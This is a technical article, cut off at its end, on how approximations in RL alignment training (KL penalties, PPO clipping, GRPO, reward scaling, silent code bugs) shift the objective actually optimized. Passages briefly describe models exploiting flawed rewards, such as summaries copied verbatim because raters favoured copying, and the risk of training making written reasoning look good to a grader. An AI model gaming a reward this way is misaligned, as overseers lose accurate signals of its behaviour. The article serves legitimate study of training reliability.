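# How practical approximations change the objective that an alignment method optimizes

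## From a stated objective to the update a program makes

Alignment training adjusts a language model so that it behaves as its designers intend, for example by following instructions and refusing harmful ones. Designers usually justify a training method by an objective, a mathematical function that scores every possible model and gives the intended one the highest score. No program maximizes that function exactly. Programs work from samples, replace the original formulas with ones that need less computation, and add choices about averaging, scaling and precision that aren't part of the objective. Any of these can change the model that training produces, often without triggering an error message.

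An extreme case occurred in 2019, when OpenAI was using human ratings to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book excerpts in a positive and happy way. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that a code refactor flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the text that raters liked least. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the same experiments, shows that raters were told to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to halt training, like the cord that stops a Toyota assembly line.

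A reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish, but this run produced fluent text because the bug also affected a second term in the objective, a penalty for straying from ordinary GPT-2 output.

### The objective on paper

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Used this way, the model is a policy, written π(y|x). Ziegler and colleagues started π as a copy of GPT-2 and kept the original fixed as the reference policy, ρ. They trained a separate network, the reward model, on raters' choices among four continuations to give each response a score, r(x, y).

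Pursuing that number alone broke the language. One sample from a run without a penalty contains the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The objective therefore charges for distance from the reference:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

E is the average over prompts and over responses that π generates, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes divergence from ρ. KL(π ‖ ρ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A divergence of 10 nats means that a typical response from π is about 22,000 times more likely under π than under ρ.

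This version, which averages over the policy's samples, is the reverse KL divergence. The forward version, KL(ρ ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) explains that the reverse penalty discourages responses that are unlikely under the reference, while the forward penalty discourages the policy from giving too little probability to responses that the reference supports.

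For the reverse penalty the best policy has a closed form. Call it q:

q(y|x) = ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that, for a given prompt, any policy π scores exactly β KL(π ‖ q) below the best achievable score, β log Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal, so q is the unique maximizer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference in this formula as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it.

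Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference, and one has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. With β = 1, the optimum gives the better response a probability of e/(e + 1), or about 0.731.

| Probability of the better response | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the reference) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 (the optimum) | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
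| 1 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

Someone who watched only the reward would rank the last policy first. The objective ranks it below doing no training at all.

The example also clarifies the GPT-2 accident, although neither published account shows the faulty line of code. Maximizing −r + β KL would have rewarded moving away from natural language, so the fluent output implies that the two sign changes to the penalty cancelled and the net objective was −r − β KL. The penalty still kept the model close to GPT-2, as designed, which made the bad output readable. In the example, the optimum of this objective is ρ exp(−r/β)/Z, which gives the better response a probability of 0.269.

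Small changes to the formula also change the optimum. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying the reward by a constant c has the same effect as dividing β by c. Doubling the rewards in the example raises the probability of the better response from 0.731 to 0.881, although the ranking of the responses stays the same. Replacing the reverse penalty with the forward one matters more as β shrinks. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for the forward penalty, which is proportional to ρ/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, this gives the better response a probability of 0.707, close to the original 0.731. With β = 0.1, the probability of the worse response is about 1 in 22,000 under the reverse penalty and about 1 in 21 under the forward penalty. If the worse response is dangerous, a programmer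 who confuses the two penalties changes how often it occurs by a factor of about a thousand.

A correct program may also fail to reach q. Ziegler and colleagues ran a test with a known reward and estimated the optimum by sampling from the reference and reweighting the samples. After 2 million sampled continuations, their policy was still well short of the optimum, and longer training closed most of the gap.

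### How samples become an update

The expected reward is a sum over every response the model could write, which is far too many to enumerate. The policy gradient is a way to find the uphill direction from samples alone. It rests on a fact of calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

∇E[r] = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

and the right-hand side is an average that sampling can estimate. The program generates a response, scores it, and changes the parameters so as to make that response more likely, in proportion to its score. This is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. A response sampled during training is a rollout.

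Raw rewards give noisy gradient estimates. Suppose the two-response policy has one parameter, the log-odds of the better response, and starts at even odds. The true gradient of the expected reward is 0.25. A rollout of the better response, with reward 1, yields an estimate of 0.5, and a rollout of the worse one, with reward 0, yields an estimate of 0. These estimates average to 0.25, but neither equals it. Subtracting the policy's average reward, 0.5, from each reward removes the noise in this example. The better response then counts +0.5 and the worse one −0.5, and both rollouts yield 0.25.

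The advantage is the difference between a response's score and the policy's average score on the same prompt. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that subtracting this average doesn't change the expected gradient. Probabilities always sum to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy, and so does any constant multiple of it. Programs get the average score in different ways. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) usually trains a second network, the critic, to predict it, and also clips the loss to limit each update. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) estimates it from several responses to the same prompt and compares them.

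The formula assumes that the rollouts come from the policy being updated, a condition called on-policy training. Generating text is slow, so programs often split a large batch of rollouts into parts and make one update per part. After the first update, the remaining rollouts come from an older version of the policy, so training is off-policy. To correct for this, the program weights each response by the importance ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), where π is the current policy and μ is the distribution that produced the response. A response that is twice as likely under π as under μ gets a weight of 2.

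### The chain from objective to code

Three approximations separate the stated objective from the update a program makes. A surrogate approximates the objective with a function that is easier to maximize. A gradient estimator approximates the surrogate's gradient, using rollouts to produce a parameter update. The code that computes this update approximates the estimator.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, follow this chain in a system that the Qwen team at Alibaba trained. Their stated objective is the expected reward of a whole response. The exact importance ratio of a response is the product of its token ratios, and such products vary widely. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1 percent more likely, the product is about 21,000. Their surrogate adds the token ratios instead of multiplying them, because a product of terms 1 + δ is close to 1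 plus the sum of the δ's when every δ is small. The approximation is accurate when each token becomes 0.01 percent more likely, giving 1.100 against an exact 1.105, but at 1 percent it gives 11 instead of 21,000.

Their gradient estimator then subtracts the average reward for the prompt and drops the contribution of tokens whose probability has moved too far. The implementation adds another discrepancy, because one program generates the responses and another computes the updates, and their separately optimized arithmetic gives slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. Rollouts are therefore a little off-policy even before the first update. Zheng and colleagues write each token's importance ratio as the product of two factors, one for this mismatch between programs and one for the staleness of the rollouts. The surrogate is reliable only while both factors stay near one.

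They tested the argument on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with the ratio correction was the most stable method. With several updates per batch, training stayed stable only when they combined clipping with a replay technique that forces the update to use the subnetworks chosen earlier. They acknowledge that replay also changes what is optimized, because the policy being trained is not quite the one that will run after training.

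### Noise, a moved optimum, or no objective

The effective objective is the function whose gradient the running code follows on average. Some approximations leave it unchanged and only add or remove noise, so a poor choice means that training needs more samples. One example is subtracting an average reward. Another is ignoring rewards that arrived before an action when judging that action, which Shen and colleagues prove does not change the expected update. Replacing rewards that have not yet arrived with a critic's estimate affects more than noise, because an inaccurate critic also shifts the expected update.

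A shift in the objective can be too small to matter. *On the Theory and Practice of GRPO* (2025) reports that GRPO's update estimates the gradient at the older policy that produced the rollouts. In one of the paper's experiments, removing the importance ratio entirely gave comparable performance, because the program refreshes the old policy every few steps.

Other approximations move the optimum. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question correctly. Plain REINFORCE maximizes the average of p over questions. A program that keeps only the correct rollouts and averages over them maximizes something close to the average of log p, and one that uses GRPO's scaling maximizes roughly the average of the arcsine of the square root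 of p. These weightings determine what the program maximizes, though programmers usually justify them as noise reduction. When the objective is the average of p, a given improvement in p counts equally on every question. With log p, each unit of improvement counts 50 times as much on a question the model gets right 1 percent of the time as on one it gets right half the time.

Davis and Recht think the choice matters less than its advocates suppose. All of these functions increase with p, so a flexible enough model at the global maximum answers every question correctly under any of them. But their argument doesn't include a KL penalty, and with one, the functions no longer share an optimum. In the two-response example with β = 1, replacing p by log p moves the optimum from 0.731 to 0.782. The penalized optimum is where the marginal gain from raising p equals the marginal penalty, so it depends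 on the function's exact shape.

An update rule may also not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, examine programs that discount a reward t steps away by a factor of γ^t, with γ below one. The correct gradient also multiplies the update at step t by γ^t, but most implementations omit that factor. In a task with two decisions, for example, suppose the agent continues past the first with probability a, then makes the rewarded choice with probability b, for a discounted return of γab. The true gradient with respect to (a, b) is (γb, γa), but without the factor γ^t the update is (γb, a). For the gradient of any smooth function, the derivative of the first component with respect to b must equal the derivative of the second with respect to a. Here those derivatives are γ and 1, so no objective has this update as its gradient.

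In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, with γ = 0, exact updates with no sampling noise drive the policy toward the worst possible behavior, a total reward of −99 when +99 was available. The flaw vanishes at γ = 1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for GPT-2, so the example mainly shows that such failures are possible, not that they occur in language-model training. Training without an objective can also succeed. Nota and Thomas point to temporal-difference learning, a standard way to predict future rewards, whose update is generally not a gradient either but still converges to a sensible answer under known conditions. Without an objective, though, there is no assurance that training climbs toward something a designer could write down and inspect.

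### Failures that raise no error

*TTrace* (2025) defines a silent bug as one that causes no crash, hang or explicit error signal but leads to a training outcome the developer did not intend. In one of its examples, the faulty program's loss curve stayed close to a correct program's for about 4,000 steps.

Such bugs are common in current software. Amazon engineers checked three training frameworks on five recent models in September and October 2026. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems, of which 32 were silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed the checks for stable training. In one case, the loading code transposed a weight matrix in all 32 experts of the model gpt-oss-20b. The matrices are square, so no check of their dimensions failed. The loss started at 17.08 instead of the correct 1.48, then fell as expected during training.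 Anyone who knew the correct starting value would have seen the error, but the downward trend did not reveal it.

In reinforcement learning, a rising reward can also make a faulty program look correct. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in the GRPO code of TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. In a correction to the KL term, the code replaced each token's importance ratio with an average over the whole response. The loss fell and the evaluation metrics improved. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published specification. Reward is an especially poor way to detect faults in the KL term. As the two-response table shows, a program without the KL penalty would push the better response's probability toward 1 and earn a higher reward than the correct program.

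### Neighboring problems and the properties at stake

The GPT-2 project also had a separate problem, a wrongly specified reward. On summarization, the raters preferred text copied from the source. The trained models copied whole sentences 98 percent of the time on news articles, and raters chose their summaries over human-written ones 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the raters about quality, but the code had worked correctly. Imagining a perfect optimizer of the objective as written helps separate reward faults from code faults. Such an optimizer would also have copied, so the fault there lay in the reward, but it would never have produced the explicit text. The same symptom can come from either source. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward in GRPO training, the model gave shorter answers but became overconfident and less accurate on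 open-ended questions.

The effective objective describes the pressure on the parameters during training. Even when the code follows the stated objective perfectly, this doesn't determine what goals, if any, the trained model has, because two models can score equally on the training prompts and behave differently elsewhere.

Designers rely on the objective for particular properties, and each can be lost in a different way. The most direct is bounded drift from the reference model. A penalty discourages drift but doesn't limit it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold a target, which was 10 nats for positive sentiment. Keeping divergence on target still protects less than it seems to. Raising the chance of a harmful reply from 1 in 10,000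 to 1 in 2 adds only 3.9 nats on that prompt, so a model can stop refusing and stay within such a target.

The GPT-2 researchers gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period in the required place. Such a penalty enforces a constraint only if it is large enough relative to the other rewards when it reaches the update. A program that overshoots the balance point and turns a moderate preference into near certainty risks losing calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A designer may also deliberately leave part of the output unrewarded, such as a model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to make that part look good to a grader. This requires the code to apply the signal to exactly the intended tokens. Wen and colleagues found that a framework's code for the model GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly excluded the token that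 ends a reply, so it never trained the model to stop.

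## PPO's code-level details and the trust region

Importance ratios reliably correct for outdated rollouts only while the new policy stays close to the one that generated those rollouts. The trust region is the set of policies close enough for the correction to be reliable. PPO's defining feature is a clip on the importance ratio, a substitute for enforcing a trust region that takes less compute. Experiments on simulated robots showed that the clip doesn't keep ratios in the intended range, and that programming details barely mentioned in the PPO paper account for much of the algorithm's success.

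### What a trust region guarantees

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. Let μ be the policy that produced the rollouts and π the policy in training. TRPO's surrogate objective, L(π), starts from the expected reward of μ and adds the advantages of π's choices, weighting each situation by how often μ reached it. It leaves out how changes in early choices affect which situations arise later.

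The two-decision task from the previous section shows how large the resulting error can be. Without discounting, its expected reward is ab, the product of the probabilities of the two right choices. If the rollouts came from a policy with a = b = 0.5, whose expected reward is 0.25, the surrogate is 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25. It differs from the true value by (a − 0.5)(b − 0.5). The difference is negligible when both changes are small, but moving to a = 1 and b = 0.1 raises the surrogate from 0.25 to 0.30 while the true expected reward falls to 0.10.

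TRPO's theory puts a limit on this error. If R is the expected discounted reward, then

R(π) ≥ L(π) − C · max KL(μ ‖ π), where C = 4Mγ/(1 − γ)²

Here M is the largest absolute advantage, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over all states. The two sides are equal when π = μ, so any policy that raises the right-hand side above its value at μ has a higher expected reward than μ. An algorithm that maximized the right-hand side at every step would therefore never make the policy worse. According to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), the guarantee also holds with π and μ exchanged in the KL divergence.

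The guarantee is too strict to use directly. With γ = 0.99 and M = 1, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 in a single state subtracts 396 from the bound, while the surrogate can rise by at most 100. Schulman and colleagues nevertheless allowed a divergence of 0.01 in their robot experiments. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit, applied the limit to the average divergence instead of the maximum, and ignored errors in the estimated advantages, and they listed all three departures themselves. On the one task where they could compute the maximum, balancing a pole on a cart, learning was somewhat slower when they limited the maximum than when they limited the average.

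*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that limiting the average KL divergence still bounds how much worse an update can make the policy, though this is a weaker guarantee than steady improvement. An average limit of 0.01 nats also allows a divergence of 10 nats in one state out of a thousand, and for a language model that state could be a rare and dangerous prompt.

A trust region limits how far the policy moves from the one that generated the latest batch, so it doesn't replace the KL penalty described in the previous section, which measures distance from a fixed reference policy. Even if no batch could raise any probability by more than a factor of 1.2, the probability of a harmful reply could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 within 47 batches.

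### The clipped loss

TRPO's constraint requires expensive calculations with second derivatives. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the same reliability from ordinary gradient steps. Let w be the importance ratio of one sampled action, which for a language model is one token, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min(w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

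The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A common choice for ε is 0.2.

If a token has probability 0.10 under the old policy and an advantage of +1, the ratio w starts at 1 and the gradient raises the token's probability. Once the probability passes 0.12, w exceeds 1.2 and the minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so the token no longer contributes any gradient. If the advantage is −1, the gradient lowers the probability until it drops below 0.08, and then the gradient becomes zero. Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, as the table shows.

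| Advantage | Ratio w | w·A | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Probability rises |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Probability rises |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Probability falls |

The loss removes the incentive to push a ratio further outside the clipping range, but it does not pull the ratio back or limit the first step. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) points out that all ratios equal one at the start, so the first step is the same with or without the clip. The size of that step depends on the optimizer. If one step adds 1 to the example token's logit (its score before the model converts scores into probabilities), the token's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.23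 and the ratio rises to 2.3.

Once clipping removes a token's gradient, other tokens in the batch can still push its ratio further, because they all share the model's parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, proved that a small step moves a clipped ratio further past the limit whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in a direction that pushes that ratio outward. They checked a million samples from standard control tasks and found this condition in 25 to 45 percent of them, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios exceeded 4, although the nominal limit was 1.2.

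Their other proof shows that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the sampled action's ratio is inside the range. Suppose a model opens its reply to some prompt with a greeting, a refusal or an answer, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the sampled rollout opens with the greeting. If training lowers the refusal's probability to one in a million and shifts the rest to the answer, the greeting's ratio is still exactly 1. The clip has no effect, although the divergence is 3.6 nats and the model has practically stopped refusing.

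### How much the details contributed

Schulman and colleagues had good reason to credit the clip in the PPO paper. They compared several losses on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. The loss with neither averaged −0.39 because its score on one task was very low.

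Engstrom and colleagues then compared the paper with OpenAI's standard implementation. They found nine additions that the paper omitted or mentioned only in passing, and called them code-level optimizations. Two alter the reward by dividing it by a running standard deviation and cutting off values beyond a preset range. Two more standardize observations and cut off extreme values. A fifth clips changes in the critic's predictions. The remaining four are a special initialization of the network weights, a learning rate that declines during training, hyperbolic tangent activations, and a cap on the overall size of the gradient.

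Some of PPO's code-level details affect only the path of training, but the reward cutoff changes the objective. With a cutoff at 10, an outcome worth 1,000 counts the same as one worth 10.

The researchers had enough computing power to fully ablate four additions: critic clipping, reward scaling, initialization and the declining learning rate. They trained agents under all 16 on-off combinations on a simulated humanoid and a two-legged walker, with five random seeds and a range of learning rates, and kept the best learning rate for each combination. Reward scaling, initialization and the declining learning rate each had a large effect, and the highest scores required all three.

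They next separated the effect of the algorithm from that of the code-level details. PPO-M is PPO with the clip but without the details, TRPO+ is TRPO with details borrowed from PPO, and PPO-NoClip is PPO with the details but without the clip. Each average score below comes from at least 80 trained agents.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
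| PPO-M | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO+ | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-NoClip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

PPO beat TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Replacing TRPO's step with PPO's, without the code-level additions, accounts for none of the gap on Walker2d, about a fifth on Hopper and two-fifths on Humanoid. Giving TRPO the additions closes about half the gap on Walker2d and nine-tenths on Hopper, and on Humanoid it raises TRPO's score by twice the gap. The additions interact with the algorithm, so no single percentage describes their share of the gap. On Walker2d, they add 557 points to PPO but only 259 to TRPO.

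Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the choice between PPO and TRPO had no significant effect once both used the same code-level details. That seems too strong for Humanoid, where TRPO+ beat PPO by 224 points and the 95 percent confidence intervals are far apart. But this exception favors TRPO, so it isn't evidence for PPO's clipping.

Tuning probably explains most of the difference between PPO-NoClip's good performance and the −0.39 in the original paper. The original comparison varied the settings of the clip and the penalty but not the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each algorithm, and the rates they selected for PPO-NoClip were four to eight times smaller than those for PPO. Small steps can keep the policy near the old one without a clip. The result therefore doesn't show that PPO works without a limit on policy change, only that settings other than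 the clip can provide one.

They also measured whether the trust region held by recording the largest ratio and the average KL divergence between successive policies during training on Humanoid. The largest ratios under PPO and PPO-M consistently exceeded the clip's limit. The average divergence stayed low compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07, but it tended to rise throughout training in PPO-M, while in PPO it peaked halfway and then fell. The declining learning rate could produce that fall, though the experiment didn't isolate the cause. The two programs enforced different trust regions despite having the same clipped objective, and the final rewards would not have shown this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises programmers to track the approximate KL divergence even when they use clipping.

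These experiments used small networks with two layers of 64 units, so the percentages don't carry over to language models. The argument about the first step still applies because it follows from the formula.

### How closely the updates followed the objective

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by the same group, examined whether the updates pointed in the right direction. The researchers computed a nearly exact gradient for the humanoid task from ten million state-action pairs and compared it with estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the amount that standard programs used per update. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was poor and got worse as training went on, and some estimates had zero or negative correlation with the true gradient. The agents kept improving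 anyway, for reasons the researchers could not fully explain.

The critic was inaccurate too. It fit its training targets well, but on the walker task its predictions were off by about 50 percent from the rewards the policy went on to collect. At the usual batch size it reduced noise only slightly, yet agents trained without a critic as a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

Ilyas and colleagues also found a problem that reducing gradient noise with larger batches did not fix. They plotted the surrogate and the true reward along the direction of an update. Early in training the two rose together, but later, steps that increased the surrogate often decreased the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's update direction matched the true reward much better, while PPO's still led to lower reward. PPO's surrogate therefore seems to have been a poor guide to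 the true reward even with less noise.

### The missing discount factor

Implementations also depart from theory by omitting the factor γ^t described in the previous section. Most programmers inherit this omission without choosing it. It is appealing in practice because, with γ = 0.99, the factor would give a decision at step 500 less than 1 percent of the weight of the first, and designers usually care about both.

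Nota and Thomas prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. They first rewrite the update as a weighted sum, over states, of the gradient of each state's discounted value. The weights depend on how often the policy visits each state, so they change with the policy, but the update omits their derivatives. The changing weights can therefore make the update's matrix of derivatives asymmetric, which is impossible for the gradient of a smooth function.

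The same flaw causes training to find the worst possible policy in their example. A single parameter controls every decision. The good action earns 1 at the first step, loses 2 at the second and leads to a gain of 100 at the end, while the bad action has the opposite payoffs. With γ = 0, the discounted objective counts only the first reward, so its true gradient favors the good action. The usual update also counts the immediate loss at the second step at full weight, and that loss outweighs the first gain. Training therefore moves the agent toward the bad action, which is worse on both the discounted and undiscounted objectives.

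Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including PPO and TRPO. All eight omit the factor, and only one of the original papers mentions it. In their October 2026 revision, they also explain the limits of the proof. The omission changes nothing in a task with a single step. On a fixed batch of data, PPO's surrogate is an ordinary function with a gradient. The difficulty concerns the whole training run, in which each new policy generates the next batch.

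*On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the usual update as a biased estimate of the gradient of the undiscounted reward. Under this more charitable reading, the undiscounted reward is the designer's stated objective.

### From robots to language models

PPO is also sensitive to small details in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training used in the GPT-2 project. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's early system for summarizing Reddit posts and documented more than 20 such details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Their 2.8-billion- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

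Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, directly affects the clip. With dropout on, the program computes a different probability for the same token each time, so the ratios differ from 1 even before the policy has changed. A random difference of 0.19 in the log-probability is enough to push a ratio past 1.2, and the clip may then discard a useful update because of noise. The same randomness makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore turned dropout off.

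Other implementation details determine which reward the policy learns from. The reward model produces a value at every token, but only the value at the end-of-text token is the response's score. They found that the earlier values were almost always negative. In one example, the score was 0.65, while earlier values were as low as −7.04. Code that read the wrong position would still receive plausible values. They also advise against the common practice of padding with the end-of-text token, because supervised training then skips that token, as in the GLM-5.3-Flash bug.

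### Clipping across a large vocabulary

A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens with very different probabilities, and a limit on ratios allows smaller absolute changes to unlikely tokens than to likely ones. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.001 reaches the limit at 0.0012, while a token with probability 0.8 can rise to 0.96. *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (2026) cites earlier evidence that ratio clipping restricts unlikely actions too much.

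Several proposals from 2026 try to bring the clip closer to the theory. TRPO's bound also has a version based on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) restates this version for language models. The average of |w − 1| over tokens from the old policy is exactly twice the total variation, so PPO's test in effect estimates the total variation from one sample. This estimate can be badly wrong. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, its |w − 1| is 9, but the total variation may be only 0.009.

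*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes DPPO, which compares the old and new policies' full next-token distributions. It blocks an update only if the divergence between them exceeds a threshold and the update would push the sampled token's probability ratio further from one. Comparing distributions over the entire vocabulary is computationally demanding, so practical versions approximate the divergence, for instance from the most likely tokens. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but converts a limit on divergence into a clipping range that depends on the token's probability.

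DPPO leaves some of PPO's weaknesses in place. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) argues that DPPO still judges the direction of an update from the one sampled token. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the concern that a single threshold may not suit every position. A method that only blocks updates also can't bring back a policy that has already left the trust region, so *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) replaces the hard cutoff with a smooth penalty whose gradient pulls the policy back.

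For safety, a test based on divergence has a drawback as well as a benefit. It allows large relative increases in the probability of rare tokens, since these hardly change the distribution. If the token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 is the first word of a harmful reply, PPO's clip would slow the increase, but a divergence test might allow it.

How tight the limit needs to be is also uncertain. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives an update like GRPO's without assuming that the rollouts come from the current policy. In the paper's experiments, clipping mattered much more than the importance ratio's correction. Widening the clip range far beyond the usual values often sped up training without making it unstable.

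### Random rewards and the clip

One claim about clipping is that it can improve a model even when the reward contains no information. Shao and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on faulty rewards, reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. It also reports that models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

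Random rewards should produce no learning on average. They don't depend on the response, so every response has an expected advantage of zero, and the expected plain policy gradient is also zero. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to a bias in the clip. Suppose each token's advantage is +1 or −1 at random. While the token's probability ratio is inside the clip range, the two cases cancel on average. Above 1.2, the clip removes the upward gradient but keeps the downward one, so the token's probability falls back on average. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.01, this happens above 0.012. It never happens for a token that starts at 0.9, because the probability would have to exceed 1. Random increases therefore persist more easily for tokens that the model already favored. Shao and colleagues argued that the clip strengthened this model's existing tendency to reason in the style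 of computer code.

If the explanation is correct, random rewards should produce no systematic gain with one update per batch, because every probability ratio is then one and clipping has no effect.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. When they gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the network's internals and attributes the improvement to memorization shortcuts that training activates. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, and the model may have learned to solve some of those questions.

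Other results count against both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* describes work that found the clipping bias too small to carry a learning signal. That work also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the original model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. The studies used different prompts, clip settings and models, which may partly explain why their results disagree.

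The clipping and contamination explanations can both be true. Contamination would explain where the correct answers came from, and clipping could explain why the model produced them more often. Neither requires the model to have become better at math in general, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent competition. Researchers can measure what a reward contributed by training the same model on random rewards for comparison. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did.

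## Reward normalization

Engstrom and colleagues found in their tests that PPO needed reward scaling and two other code-level details to reach its highest scores. GRPO rescales rewards separately for each prompt. Programmers usually think of rescaling as a way to keep updates at a steady size, but it can also change the objective. Dividing by a constant only shifts the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Dividing by a quantity that varies with the prompt, the outcome or the current policy can change which policy is best, and this change often doesn't show up in accuracy.

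### Constant scaling and clipping

Dividing every reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying β by it. In the two-response example, the reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 under the reference policy. Dividing by this standard deviation doubles the rewards and, with β = 1, moves the optimum from 0.731 to 0.881.

Without a KL penalty, dividing the reward by a constant changes the size of the steps but not the optimum. Adam, the usual optimizer, cancels most of the change in step size because it divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large the gradient has been.

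Clipping rewards distorts the objective more than scaling them does. DeepMind's early Atari agents clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings could work for dozens of games with very different scores. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) pointed out that clipping can lead to qualitatively different behavior. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a 10-point pellet and a 200-point ghost both count as 1. The paper proposed rescaling the network's learning targets instead, which made clipping unnecessary.

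### GRPO's advantage

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced GRPO in 2024 to train a mathematics model without PPO's critic. For each prompt the program samples a group of G responses, scores them, and gives response i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

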